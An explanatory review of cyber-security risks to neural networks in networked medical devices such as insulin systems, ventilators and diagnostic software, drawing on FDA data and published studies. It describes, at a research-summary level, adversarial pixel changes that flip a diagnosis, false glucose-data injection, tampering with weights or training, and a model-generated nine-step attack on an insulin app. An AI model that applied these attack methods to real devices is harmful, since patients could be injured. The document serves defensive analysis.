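# Cyber-security of neural-network inference in networked medical devices

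## Medical devices with neural networks inside, and the basic terms

A medical device is an instrument, machine or piece of software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring or treating people. Many devices now contain a computer, and many of those computers exchange data with other equipment. For example, a bedside monitor sends readings to a nurses' station, a glucose sensor sends them to a phone, and a scanner sends images to the hospital's archive. A growing number of devices also run a neural network, a kind of program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such networks can detect an abnormal heart rhythm, mark a suspicious area on a mammogram or estimate how much insulin a person needs.

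### What is on the market

Public counts of medical devices with artificial intelligence (AI) usually come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists those it has authorised for sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the list on 15 October 2026, up from 1,016 in December 2024. Each entry is one authorisation, so a product appears again when a new version is authorised. After merging versions, Alshahrani counted 1,195 distinct devices. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

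Most of these devices analyse images. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries (76.2%), cardiovascular medicine for 154 (9.5%) and neurology for 73 (4.5%); no other specialty reaches 2%. About a quarter of all entries are ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI that the user may not notice. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) sorted the earlier 1,016 authorisations by what the AI does. Quantitative image analysis was the most common use, though its share had been falling.

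The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it cautions on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the list is not comprehensive. The list shows which devices are authorised for sale but not how many patients each one reaches. "AI-enabled" also covers more than neural networks. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) examined 15 authorised devices and found that some used older, simpler statistical methods. They had to guess the technique used in seven of the 15. According to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as of September 2026.

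### Ventilators, glucose systems and diagnostic software

An intensive-care ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Someone has to set the number of breaths per minute and the pressure behind each breath, and adjust both as the patient changes. *Concept for the testing of automated functions in therapeutic medical devices* (Henn, Kabuth and colleagues, 2022) uses the control of minute volume, the amount of air breathed per minute, as an example of a task to automate. In its model, a high body mass index combined with certain ventilator settings can lead to harm, so the right settings depend on the patient. The paper discusses automation in general, whatever the algorithm. An embedded neural network, which runs on the device's own hardware, could read pressure, flow and blood oxygen and propose new settings, but ventilators that work this way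 are uncommon. Anaesthesiology, the FDA panel that reviews ventilators, has 30 entries on the list, and most of those since 2023 are home tests for sleep apnoea or software that analyses lung sounds.

Glucose systems are also few, but they are much more closely tied to treatment. The clinical chemistry panel, which covers such products, has just nine entries. A person with diabetes who takes insulin must judge each dose, because too little leaves blood sugar high and too much can drive it dangerously low. Mitra and colleagues describe an authorised phone app that predicts the insulin dose from glucose readings. The patient types in the readings, or they arrive through the cloud from a meter or a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. People use these products at home, without a clinician watching.

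It is easy to confuse these advisory apps with automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor, an algorithm and a pump adjust the insulin by themselves. Mitra and colleagues found in 2025 that the automated systems on the market did not yet use machine learning. As far as neural networks go, this seems still to hold. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, sort the control algorithms of the commercial systems into three main classes:

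- Model predictive control forecasts glucose with a mathematical model of the patient and picks the insulin that should keep it nearest the target.
- Proportional-integral-derivative control reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed of change.
- Fuzzy logic encodes clinicians' rules of thumb.

The manufacturer Diabeloop, which won FDA clearance for an insulin algorithm in December 2025, calls its algorithms self-learning without saying what kind of mathematics they use, so it is unclear what "learning" means here. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI that includes any algorithm that adapts to the patient. Some marketed systems would qualify under that definition.

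Neural networks already dose insulin in small trials. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews one pilot study in which a neural-network controller kept glucose in the desired range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established predictive algorithm, while using a sixth of the computation. Insulin pumps have small processors and batteries, so the need for less computation is a practical reason to expect such controllers in products.

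Neural networks are already routine in diagnostic software. The software takes a mammogram, a photograph of the retina, live video from an endoscope, or an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) and produces a label, a score or an outline around something suspicious. The 15 devices that Mitra and colleagues studied include a deep neural network that looks for abnormal rhythms in electrocardiograms and another that detects diabetic eye disease.

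### From the sensor to the patient

Suppose a person's continuous glucose monitor reads 210 mg/dL, which is high, just before bedtime. The monitor's sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between the cells. This value lags behind blood glucose, and Al-Dhaleai and colleagues explain that the delay matters most when levels change quickly, after a meal or during exercise. A transmitter then sends the reading by radio to a phone or a controller.

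Software there prepares the number for the network, a step engineers call preprocessing. It might check the time stamp, discard impossible values, fill gaps and rescale the rest, then combine the new reading with the last few hours of readings, the recent insulin doses and any meal the wearer has entered. The network receives only the output of this step.

The network now computes a forecast, say 230 mg/dL in half an hour, and further code turns it into a suggestion of two units of insulin. In an advisory system, the wearer decides whether to follow the suggestion, while an automated system sends the command straight to the pump. The pump is the actuator, the part that does something physical. Galeano and colleagues report that automated systems commonly repeat this cycle every five minutes and look 30 to 60 minutes ahead. The insulin, which can't be removed once delivered, begins to work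 after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The following readings show its effect, and the cycle continues.

In other devices, this path is longer or shorter. A ventilator can contain nearly all of it in one housing, from the pressure sensor to the valve, with a clinician at the screen to accept or refuse a proposed setting. A mammogram goes from the scanner to the image archive, then to a server that runs the network, and finally to a radiologist's workstation. This may take hours, and no new measurement follows to correct a mistake.

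### What the network computes, and where

As a formula, a neural network is a function

y = f(x; w)

where x is the input, y the output and w the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the network computes. The input is a list of numbers. Ten seconds of a heart trace, sampled 500 times a second, makes 5,000 of them. The output may be one number, such as a dose, or a score for each possible diagnosis. In between, the network works in layers. A small one with two layers computes

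h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ make up the weights w. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights (W₁ or W₂) and adds further weights (b₁ or b₂), and the first layer then replaces every negative result with zero. Without that step, the two layers would be equivalent to one, and the network could represent only a weighted sum. Networks for medical images stack many such layers and can have millions of weights.

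Training is the search for good weights. Developers collect N examples with known answers, for instance heart traces that cardiologists have labelled, and adjust w in many small steps to reduce the average error

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the known answer for example i and ℓ measures how far the output lies from it. The manufacturer normally does this on powerful computers before the device reaches any patient. Inference is one run of the trained network on a new input, and the weights stay as they are while it happens. (A manufacturer can ship new weights in a software update, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on plans that set out such changes in advance.)

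If the computation runs correctly, the same input and weights give the same output, apart from small rounding differences. An attacker who wants to change the result during use must therefore alter the input, the weights or the computation, or change the output on its way to the pump or the screen.

How hard that is depends partly on where the inference runs. *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* (Akkaoui, Zahidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedded system as a combination of hardware and software that does a specific job under real-time constraints. A network inside the pump or ventilator can produce its output without an outside connection, but it must fit the hardware. This is becoming easier. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an insulin-dosing network that takes up 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb in the previous version. In 99% of cases, its small automatic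 doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. A one-week test in six adults was enough to show that the network works, but was far too small and short to establish that it is safe.

A phone has more computing power, but it also runs a general-purpose operating system and whatever other apps the owner has installed. A cloud server has even more power, but the result then depends on an internet connection. Real products mix these arrangements. In the dose-predicting app that Mitra and colleagues describe, some components run on the phone and others can run either there or in the cloud. Regulators distinguish software *in* a medical device, which comes with its manufacturer's hardware, from software *as* a medical device, which runs on an ordinary computer or phone and counts as a device in its own right.

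### Devices that inform, propose or act

A device that informs gives a finding or a score but does not recommend a treatment. A device that proposes recommends a specific step, such as a dose or a pressure, for a person to accept or reject. A device that acts carries out the step itself. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 similarly grades generative AI devices by their autonomy and by the consequences of a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The scale runs from giving a health risk score to prescribing medication.

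Henn and colleagues consider ventilation in which the device acts on its own, so the clinician has no part in the control loop and can leave the room. The device must then handle every situation within its intended use, or at least warn somebody in time.

The middle category is less safe than it looks, because a person who accepts nearly every proposal offers little protection against a wrong one. In a Chinese hospital trial that Rodrigues and colleagues review, a machine-learning system proposed insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes, and the doctors adopted 98.9% of its recommendations. Glucose control was no worse than under senior endocrinologists, so the doctors may well have been right to agree. But they were specialists on specialised wards, and a patient alone with a phone has less to check a dose against.

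### Harm, hazard, risk and essential performance

Most medical-device safety terms come from two international standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 60601-1 on electrical medical equipment. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so ISO 14971 adds an intermediate step, the *hazardous situation*, in which someone is exposed to the hazard.

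| Device | Hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator that proposes settings | Excessive airway pressure | A clinician accepts the setting for a patient whose lungs cannot bear it | Lung injury |
| Glucose system that suggests insulin | Too much insulin | The patient takes the dose and goes to sleep | Severe low blood sugar, seizure, death |
| Heart-trace analysis | A dangerous rhythm labelled as normal | A doctor relies on the label and sends the patient home | Stroke or cardiac arrest |

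*Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. Henn and colleagues follow the usual practice of placing each scenario in a matrix of probability and severity, which shows whether the risk is acceptable. A mild skin reaction may be tolerable even if fairly common, while a fatal overdose has to be extremely rare. No device is free from all risk, so *safety* here means freedom from unacceptable risk.

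*Essential performance* is clinical performance whose loss, or degradation beyond stated limits, would create an unacceptable risk. For an intensive-care ventilator, it includes delivering breaths within the operator's set limits or raising an alarm. Storing last month's reports would not normally qualify. The manufacturer determines whether a neural network's output is part of essential performance, and the answer depends a good deal on whether the device informs, proposes or acts.

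### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*Security* is the protection of a device and its data against deliberate misuse. Specialists usually divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read information such as a patient's glucose history or the weights that a manufacturer paid to train. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or software without permission; with a neural network, this also covers the output of each inference. Availability means that the device and its data are there when someone needs them.

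These aims can conflict at the bedside. A long password on a ventilator keeps strangers away from its settings, but it also delays a nurse whose patient is suffocating. Failures of each aim also have different effects. A stolen record harms the patient's privacy but doesn't change the treatment. A monitor that goes dark is dangerous, but staff can see that it has failed. When integrity fails, the screen may still show a plausible but wrong number, and staff may use it to decide the next dose.

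## Why a cyber-attack on a device is a safety problem

In *Cyber-Security of Neural Networks in Medical Devices*, Becker (2020) argues that manufacturers can no longer guarantee the safety of networked devices without adequate security measures. He writes from industrial experience about the design of a modern intensive-care ventilator. He says the security measures must also cover the neural networks inside the devices, so that attackers cannot influence the inferences. He therefore rejects the long-standing division between safety engineers, who asked what happens when a part wears out or a nurse presses the wrong key, and security specialists, who asked who might steal patient records.

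Becker attributes the problem to two trends. European and national initiatives and changes in standards have sharply raised demand for interconnected devices, and economic pressure favours support functions that use AI. As more devices join a network, more of them become targets. His claim about safety would also apply to a ventilator without a neural network, so it is worth testing separately before asking what a neural network adds.

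### From a network connection to a harmed patient

The claim rests on an argument with four premises:

1. An attacker can reach the device.
2. An attacker who has reached it can alter or stop one of its functions.
3. That function affects a patient's treatment.
4. Safeguards designed for accidental faults do not reliably stop a deliberate opponent.

If all four hold, a manufacturer who has considered only accidents has overlooked some of the ways the device can hurt someone. How well they hold depends on the device.

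*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) argues that the "air gap" between safety systems and the outside world, which manufacturers could once cite, is often a myth because these systems now consist of ordinary commercial hardware and software and communicate through standard network equipment. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. The guidance also applies to devices without a network connection, since USB sticks and CDs carry data too.

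This is a sensible assumption for a designer, but it is not a finding about hospitals. Some attacks require the attacker to be close by. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) looked for known weaknesses in the equipment that works with 20 authorised AI devices. An attacker could exploit some of them over the internet, but others only from within Bluetooth or infrared range. The FDA accepts that an assessment of a simple thermometer with no connections may find only limited risk. The risk grows if the same thermometer joins a network or becomes part of a safety-critical control loop.

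An attacker who gains access to a system may still be unable to do much. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) describe a conference speaker who claimed in 2013 that he could hijack an airliner with an Android phone, which he had demonstrated on a flight simulator. They think a proper analysis would show that the simulated conditions were unrealistic and that the hack would not work on certified flight systems. For medical devices, it likewise matters whether the researcher attacked the product itself or a substitute.

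Stopping a function usually takes less skill than altering it in a chosen way. Criminals who spread ransomware, which encrypts files and makes the systems that rely on them unusable, can disable a ventilator's supporting computers without knowing anything about ventilation. Read access to a device may also help an attacker. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that someone who can read an insulin pump's data and also alter glucose readings could use the data to choose more effective false values, aread-access risk that seems low when an assessor considers the pump alone.

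Whether the function affects treatment depends on what the device is for. Elnawawy and colleagues considered the worst result of a wrong output for each of their 20 devices, and judged that it could be death for eight and blindness for two more. They based these judgements largely on the manufacturers' descriptions, not on observed injuries. They also picked the devices for variety, so eight in 20 is not a rate for the whole market. A device that only provides information can also do harm if it stops working. If a scanner fails while a stroke patient waits, the delay is dangerous. The FDA includes delayed or denied care among the harms that manufacturers must consider.

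### Why fault statistics fail against an attacker

Safety engineers have good methods for dealing with accidental faults, and one of the simplest is to install two of something. Suppose a ventilator measures airway pressure through two channels, each with its own sensor and processor, and the patient is safe as long as one of them works. Each channel fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour, or about once in 14 months of running. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur in the same hour is

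1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

or about once in 11,000 years.

Now suppose that both channels run the same software and that an attacker finds a flaw in it. One exploit, meaning a working method of using the flaw, defeats both channels. If p is the probability that a channel fails by accident in a given hour, and q the probability of a successful attack in that hour, then roughly

P(both fail) ≈ p² + q

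Suppose, for illustration, that q is one in a million. The total is then about a hundred times what the engineers calculated. A third identical channel would cut the accidental part to one in a trillion but would not change q.

In a fleet of 10,000 such ventilators, an attacker with a working exploit could also strike every one within reach on the same night. Accidents would cause a double failure in the fleet about every 14 months, in one ventilator at a time, so staff could deal with each case as it came.

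Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are statistically independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, which Becker cites, consider claims of independence rarely if ever correct for software, even when nobody is attacking it. In experiments, separately written versions of the same program often failed on the same inputs. Using several versions still helped, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

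They express this in a formula for two systems that watch a network for intruders. Let x be a particular attack, P(x) the probability that it comes next, and θ₁(x) and θ₂(x) the probabilities that each system misses it. For a given attack, they treat the two misses as independent. Over all attacks,

P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ₁(x) θ₂(x) = Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the average miss rates, and the covariance, cov, measures how much the two systems tend to miss the same attacks. If each system misses 1% of attacks and the covariance is zero, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if the same 1% of attacks always defeats both systems, the covariance is 0.0099 and one attack in 100 gets through, so the second system adds no protection. In some experiments on software faults, the covariance was far larger than the product Q₁Q₂.

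An attacker can make this worse by choosing x. Accidents fall in that 1% of cases only by chance, but an attacker who finds those cases can use only them. The miss rate then rises from 1% to 100%, although neither system has changed.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability has a place in security. Although an attack is deliberate, the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful one will come, and probability can express that uncertainty as a degree of belief. The FDA, however, says manufacturers cannot quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It asks them to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could make use of a weakness.

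The two positions are closer than they look, because Littlewood and Strigini concede that the probabilities are hard to estimate, and nearly impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. They want to use probability mainly to compare designs and expose assumptions. It is good for that, but it doesn't let a manufacturer claim a rate of one failure in 100 million hours against an intelligent opponent.

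Redundancy can also help against attackers. An intruder has to repeat the work for each server if each has its own well-chosen password. But if the servers share a defect, attacking them all takes little extra effort, and if breaking into one lets the intruder corrupt the others, every added server is another way in. It therefore helps to make the channels different, ideally so that each is strong where the other is weak. For example, a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure limits the pressure whatever the software does. Because some safeguards against accidents also stop attackers, the fourth premise needs the word "reliably".

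Engineers also use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they examine how each component of a system might fail and with what effect. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, this method could assess a glucose meter or a phone individually, but would not show how a weakness in one of them spreads through the system to the neural network's prediction. An attacker can combine a weakness in the meter with another in the phone, even if neither looks serious alone.

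### Security-informed safety

Bloomfield and colleagues summed up the case for joining safety and security in the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe." They describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. For a ventilator, the environment includes both the patient, whom safety measures protect, and any intruder on the hospital network, whom security measures must keep out.

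Their method starts from the safety case, a structured argument that supports claims about a system with evidence. They sketched one for a simple device, such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, then checked each claim to see how considering security would change it. The hazards stayed the same, because an overdose is dangerous whether a worn part or an intruder causes it. But the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident could change, because they had written the original case on the assumption that nobody meant any harm.

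Several claims then needed more support. The claim that the device a hospital receives is equivalent to the one experts evaluated now has to hold even if somebody tampers with the supply chain. The claim that the device will remain adequate also needs more support, because attackers improve while an installed pump changes little, and hospitals may have to replace it earlier than planned. The evidence itself needs rechecking, since someone could corrupt a testing tool so that it doesn't report what it finds. Bloomfield and colleagues also added a new claim, that the device does not make attacks on itself or other systems easier.

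These points come from a deliberately simple example. It shows where a safety argument has to change, but it is not evidence that devices developed this way harm fewer patients.

The idea has since spread. Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues applied it to the safety demonstration of a smart device in *Security-Informed Safety*. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted the slogan in *Security-informed safety* (2023) and called a safety case that ignores security incomplete and unconvincing. The FDA now treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, and Becker wants a security-informed safety analysis from the earliest steps of development. Practical methods have developed more slowly. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a British club of safety engineers, still found little guidance on building a single argument that covers both safety and security.

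The claim that a device must be secure to be safe makes sense if safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. Under that definition, nobody can call a device safe without having judged the risk from attacks as well as accidents. If safety required complete security, no device would be safe, because the FDA says that no device can be completely secure.

### What a neural network adds

Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen (2022), in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, observe that the ordinary accidents are the same for a medical device with or without AI, but that AI adds a further layer of complexity. A comparison with a conventional insulin calculator shows what is in that layer. Such a calculator may use the rule

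dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor

With a target of 110 mg/dL and a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a glucose reading of 210 mg/dL gives a dose of two units of insulin. Anyone can repeat the calculation and see from the rule that an error of 1 mg/dL in the reading changes the dose by 0.02 units. An inspector who suspects tampering can work out what the dose should have been.

A neural network has no such rule to check against, because its developers have examples with known answers but no full specification of the right output for every possible input. In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, Chase, Coley and colleagues (2026) warn that the outputs of AI components may not follow a specification or stay within a well-defined range. Their paper, from the American research organisation MITRE, draws on interviews with manufacturers,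 hospitals and security firms. Programmers can follow ordinary software's calculations step by step to find out why it went wrong, but following a neural network's calculations rarely explains why it gave a particular answer.

Chase and colleagues also list outputs that vary from run to run, even with identical inputs. This occurs mainly in generative models. A diagnostic or dosing network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can rerun a stored input and compare the new output with the original. A difference would suggest that someone had altered the weights or the computation. But if the stored input was false, the outputs would still match, and the investigator would not detect the problem this way.

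It is also hard to predict how much a network's output will change when its input changes slightly, and sometimes it changes a great deal. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, describes an attack in which altered pixels in a medical image lead a network to label benign tissue as malignant. The network gives the wrong label with more than 99% confidence, as it did the right one. The attack leaves no trace in the AI system because it doesn't change the program or the weights.

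Kiener concludes that the risk is inseparable from procedures that rely on such systems. This goes a little too far, since an attacker still needs access to the image, and a hospital can make that difficult. He accepts that investigators might discover a break-in at the computer that stored the images. Even then, they might be unable to tell whether the intruder had changed any.

A network's behaviour is also stored as data. A reviewer can read a changed line of ordinary code and often see what it does. A change to the weights replaces some numbers among thousands or millions, and comparing them with the originals shows that they differ but gives little idea of how the change will affect a patient. Chase and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the weights and the training and test data as well as the program.

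A single attack of this kind can affect many patients. Biasin and colleagues note that damaging a model or a shared AI service causes widespread rather than local harm, and according to Chase and colleagues, interference with training would carry over into every deployed system. A corrupted update to ordinary software would spread just as widely, but neural networks differ mainly in that a harmful change is so hard to recognise by inspection.

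Finally, a wrong output can look reasonable, so even a clinician may not notice it. Elnawawy and colleagues explain that measurements differ widely between patients with the same condition, so an odd value may be correct. They add that many devices are used in emergencies or rare procedures, when the clinician has no earlier readings from the patient for comparison.

The harm these properties can do depends on what the networks are used for, and few control treatment so far. Chase and colleagues found that manufacturers and hospitals were very cautious about giving AI a direct role in treatment.

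### Why not just command the pump?

An obvious objection is that an intruder who can reach an insulin system could more easily command the pump to deliver ten units than cause a neural network to make a wrong inference. On this view, work on the security of inferences protects against the harder attack while leaving the easier one open.

If a pump obeys commands without checking where they come from, or if an attacker already controls a device's main software, the neural network makes no difference. A manufacturer with limited time should fix those problems first.

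The objection is also right that false data can mislead any software. Guidance from the University of York describes how falsified data sent to an autonomous vehicle's speed planner, which uses no machine learning, could make the vehicle hit obstacles that its sensors had detected. The insulin rule above is also vulnerable. If a person's glucose is 80 mg/dL but the calculator receives 300, it recommends 3.8 units. By the same rule, that dose would lower glucose by 190 mg/dL, more than twice the person's actual level.

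An attacker who can reach one part of a glucose system may not be able to reach the others, because the parts often come from different companies and each may have its own weaknesses. Elnawawy and colleagues assumed that both the pump and the server running the network were secure, yet could still make a forecasting network produce wrong predictions by altering only the glucose readings. In a real system of this kind, the pump would then receive a genuine command from the right sender, so checking the command's origin would not catch the earlier error.

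The company that makes the app may have little control over that earlier step. Elnawawy and colleagues describe an app that accepts readings from nine models of continuous glucose monitor by various makers, and from any approved fingertip meter. Mitra and colleagues list third-party equipment as one reason devices with machine learning have such a broad attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could insert, read or change something.

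Diagnostic software produces findings rather than controlling a device such as a pump, so an attacker who wants a doctor to overlook a tumour has to change the scan, the inference or the report. Changing the report may well be easiest. But if the hospital protects its reports and neglects its stored images, it will be easier to alter the images that the neural network takes as input.

The evidence for this reply comes from a laboratory. Elnawawy and colleagues used a public dataset and a published forecasting model because the commercial product's method was secret, and they knew of no real attack on this type of glucose system. The objection is therefore a fair reason for manufacturers to close the direct routes first, but they should also address the indirect ones, because closing each direct route makes those more attractive to attackers.

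### Where safety and security conflict

Security measures can themselves put patients at risk, as when a password delays a nurse in an emergency. The designer of a ventilator might therefore let anyone increase the oxygen without a password and require one only for changes that can wait. Another option is an emergency override, which would ideally work at once and record each use. Both options give a stranger in the room some control of the ventilator, but this may be acceptable because a stranger at the bedside could just as easily pull out the breathing tube. An override that also worked over the network would be far more dangerous, because it would give the same control to someone in another country.

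Once a flaw becomes known, every day without a patch gives attackers more time, but a hasty patch can introduce a new fault, so the manufacturer has to test the device again. Secure and timely patching is one of the security objectives the FDA considers when it reviews a device. The agency has also tried to reduce delays by limiting when manufacturers must notify it. According to its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), they generally need not give advance notice of routine security patches, though they still have to test them. They do have to notify the agency about a small number of corrections for flaws that may pose a risk to health.

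Elnawawy and colleagues report that medical devices typically do not receive routine security updates. They give the example of a retinal camera that came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. The vendor chose not to release a patch for one of those flaws because it expected most users to move to Windows 10.

Neural networks make retesting harder. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often work out which functions the change affects, but retraining a network to resist an attack may change its outputs for patients unaffected by the attack. The manufacturer then has to measure its accuracy again. Chase and colleagues describe a related choice between a locked network, which learns only during development, and an adaptive one, which keeps learning in use. An adaptive network can improve sooner, but it may change without being compared against a fixed set of test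 cases that could have revealed an attack, and attackers have more opportunity to feed it harmful data. A locked network is more predictable but slower to update.

Shutting down is another measure that can backfire. Many safety systems stop the equipment when they detect a fault; a stationary train, for example, is safer than one with faulty brakes. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that this makes denial-of-service attacks, which aim only to put a system out of action, relatively easy. The attacker only has to trigger the stop, not take control. Stopping a ventilator may kill the patient.

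The right response can be hard to choose. An insulin system could reject any glucose reading whose source it cannot verify and suspend automatic dosing until a valid one arrives. This protects the wearer against forged readings, but it lets an attacker stop the insulin just by jamming the radio link. A person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill after some hours without insulin. If the system instead continues dosing at a fixed, low rate, jamming does less harm, but the wearer may receive insulin while glucose is already falling.

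For this reason, the FDA recommends assessing safety and security risks separately and checking that measures taken for one do not create new risks for the other. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that some compromises will be unavoidable and that it will be hard to show that the remaining security risk is as low as reasonably practicable. For the insulin system, someone has to decide how long the pump may run without a trusted reading, which depends on both the patient and the attacker.

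## How exposed devices are and what attacks have been recorded

How serious these compromises are depends on how often attackers reach medical devices and what they do with that access. The published evidence ranges from lists of software flaws to studies of patient deaths, and the different kinds are easy to confuse. For example, a flaw in an insulin pump makes an attack possible but doesn't show that anyone has attacked a pump.

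### From exposure to harm

Five terms help to keep the evidence apart.

| Step | Meaning | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | An attacker can reach the device, over the internet or from within radio range | A scan that finds the device, or a description of its connections |
| Vulnerability | The device has a flaw that someone could misuse | An analysis by the manufacturer or a researcher |
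| Exploit | Someone has a working method of using the flaw | A demonstration |
| Incident | Someone has attacked a system in actual use | Logs or other traces of the intrusion |
| Harm | A patient has suffered because of the incident | A clinical investigation, or a comparison of many patients' outcomes |

An attacker doesn't always need every step, since a stolen password may give access to a device that has no software flaw. But evidence for one step does not establish the next. Evidence is also scarcer for steps further down the table, because anyone can look up flaws in a public list, while proving harm requires investigating a patient's injury or comparing outcomes across hospitals.

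A device's exposure depends a good deal on where it is. Elnawawy and colleagues expect hospitals to have larger security budgets, and so better protection, than patients at home. They also consider software that people install on their own computers more exposed than software sold with its own hardware, because each combination of computer and operating system has its own flaws. Hospitals also make mistakes, and *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by the security company Trend Micro, covers medical-image servers that are exposed to the open internet.

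### Counting known flaws

The most quoted count comes from a 2023 report by Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share information about threats. According to Mitra and colleagues' summary, the report found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 products from 117 vendors. Public exploits existed for 160 of them (16%), so attackers would not have had to devise their own. Mitra and colleagues attribute 741 of the vulnerabilities to health IT applications and 292 to moderate-risk devices such as scanners, patient monitors and infusion pumps. These add up to 1,033, more than the 993 reported, so the two groups presumably overlap.

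The figures average about one known flaw per product, but they don't show how likely a given product is to have one. Mitra and colleagues do not explain how Health-ISAC chose the products or how closely it examined them. This matters because a product that nobody has examined has no known flaws. A high count may mean that a manufacturer writes poor software, or that it looks for flaws and publishes what it finds.

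Mitra and colleagues also cite a US Federal Bureau of Investigation notice reporting that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals, including non-medical ones, have known critical vulnerabilities. This is a share of installed devices, so a single flaw shared by a thousand identical pumps makes all thousand count as vulnerable.

In an older search, members of the same research group collected US government alerts from 1999 to 2018 that contained medical keywords and read 140 of them by hand. The most common problems were poor handling of passwords and other credentials, weak limits on what each user may do, ways for a user to gain extra privileges, and programming errors that let data overflow the memory set aside for it. Eighteen of the vulnerabilities had public exploits. All these problems are familiar from ordinary software, and an attacker could use any of them without knowing whether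 the device contains a neural network.

### What the surveys of AI devices measured

Two surveys from the University of British Columbia address neural networks more directly. Both teams worked from documents and did not test any commercial products.

For the 2024 survey, Elnawawy and colleagues chose 20 devices from 13 of the 15 medical specialties then on the FDA's list. They wanted a mix of hospital and home use, and equal numbers of programs sold alone and programs sold with hardware. They excluded dental and haematology devices because there was too little public information about them.

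They first looked for each device's algorithm in the summary the manufacturer submitted to the FDA, then on the manufacturer's website. If neither named it, they found a published algorithm that did the same task with similar inputs and assumed the device used something like it. For example, they assumed that a product for finding lesions in endoscopy video uses a convolutional neural network, a common type for images, because researchers had used one successfully for that task. They then searched the literature for attacks on each algorithm and found that most were vulnerable to attacks during inference.

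This method can show that a danger deserves investigation. It can't show that a product is vulnerable, as the team itself makes clear. The manufacturer may use a different algorithm or reject suspicious inputs before they reach the network. (The team's laboratory attack on glucose forecasts also used a published model, not a product.)

Mitra and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of 15 devices were susceptible to false data injection, in which an attacker replaces or alters the measurements that reach the network. For 11 of the 15, they cite a specific known weakness in something the device relies on or connects to, such as a phone's operating system, a glucose meter, a camera or an image archive. For the other four, they list only a general route such as Bluetooth or the internet. "Susceptible" therefore means roughly that published research describes an attack on the kind of algorithm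 the device uses or probably uses, and that an attacker might have a way in. The figure is not a success rate from attempted attacks. Several devices appear in both surveys, so the samples cannot be added together.

Mitra and colleagues also had a language model describe how an attacker might target an insulin-dosing app, starting from a flaw in the patient's home Wi-Fi router. The scenario has nine steps and ends with the patient receiving too much insulin. A manufacturer could use such a scenario to look for missing protections. The researchers did not carry out the attack, so it belongs with the vulnerabilities in the table above rather than the exploits.

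### Security recalls

The FDA defines a recall as a manufacturer's action to correct a device that breaks the agency's rules or to remove it from the market. Many recalled devices stay in use while the manufacturer changes their software or instructions. Class 1, the most serious, covers faults that could well cause serious injury or death. Class 2 covers faults whose likely harm is temporary or reversible, or that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

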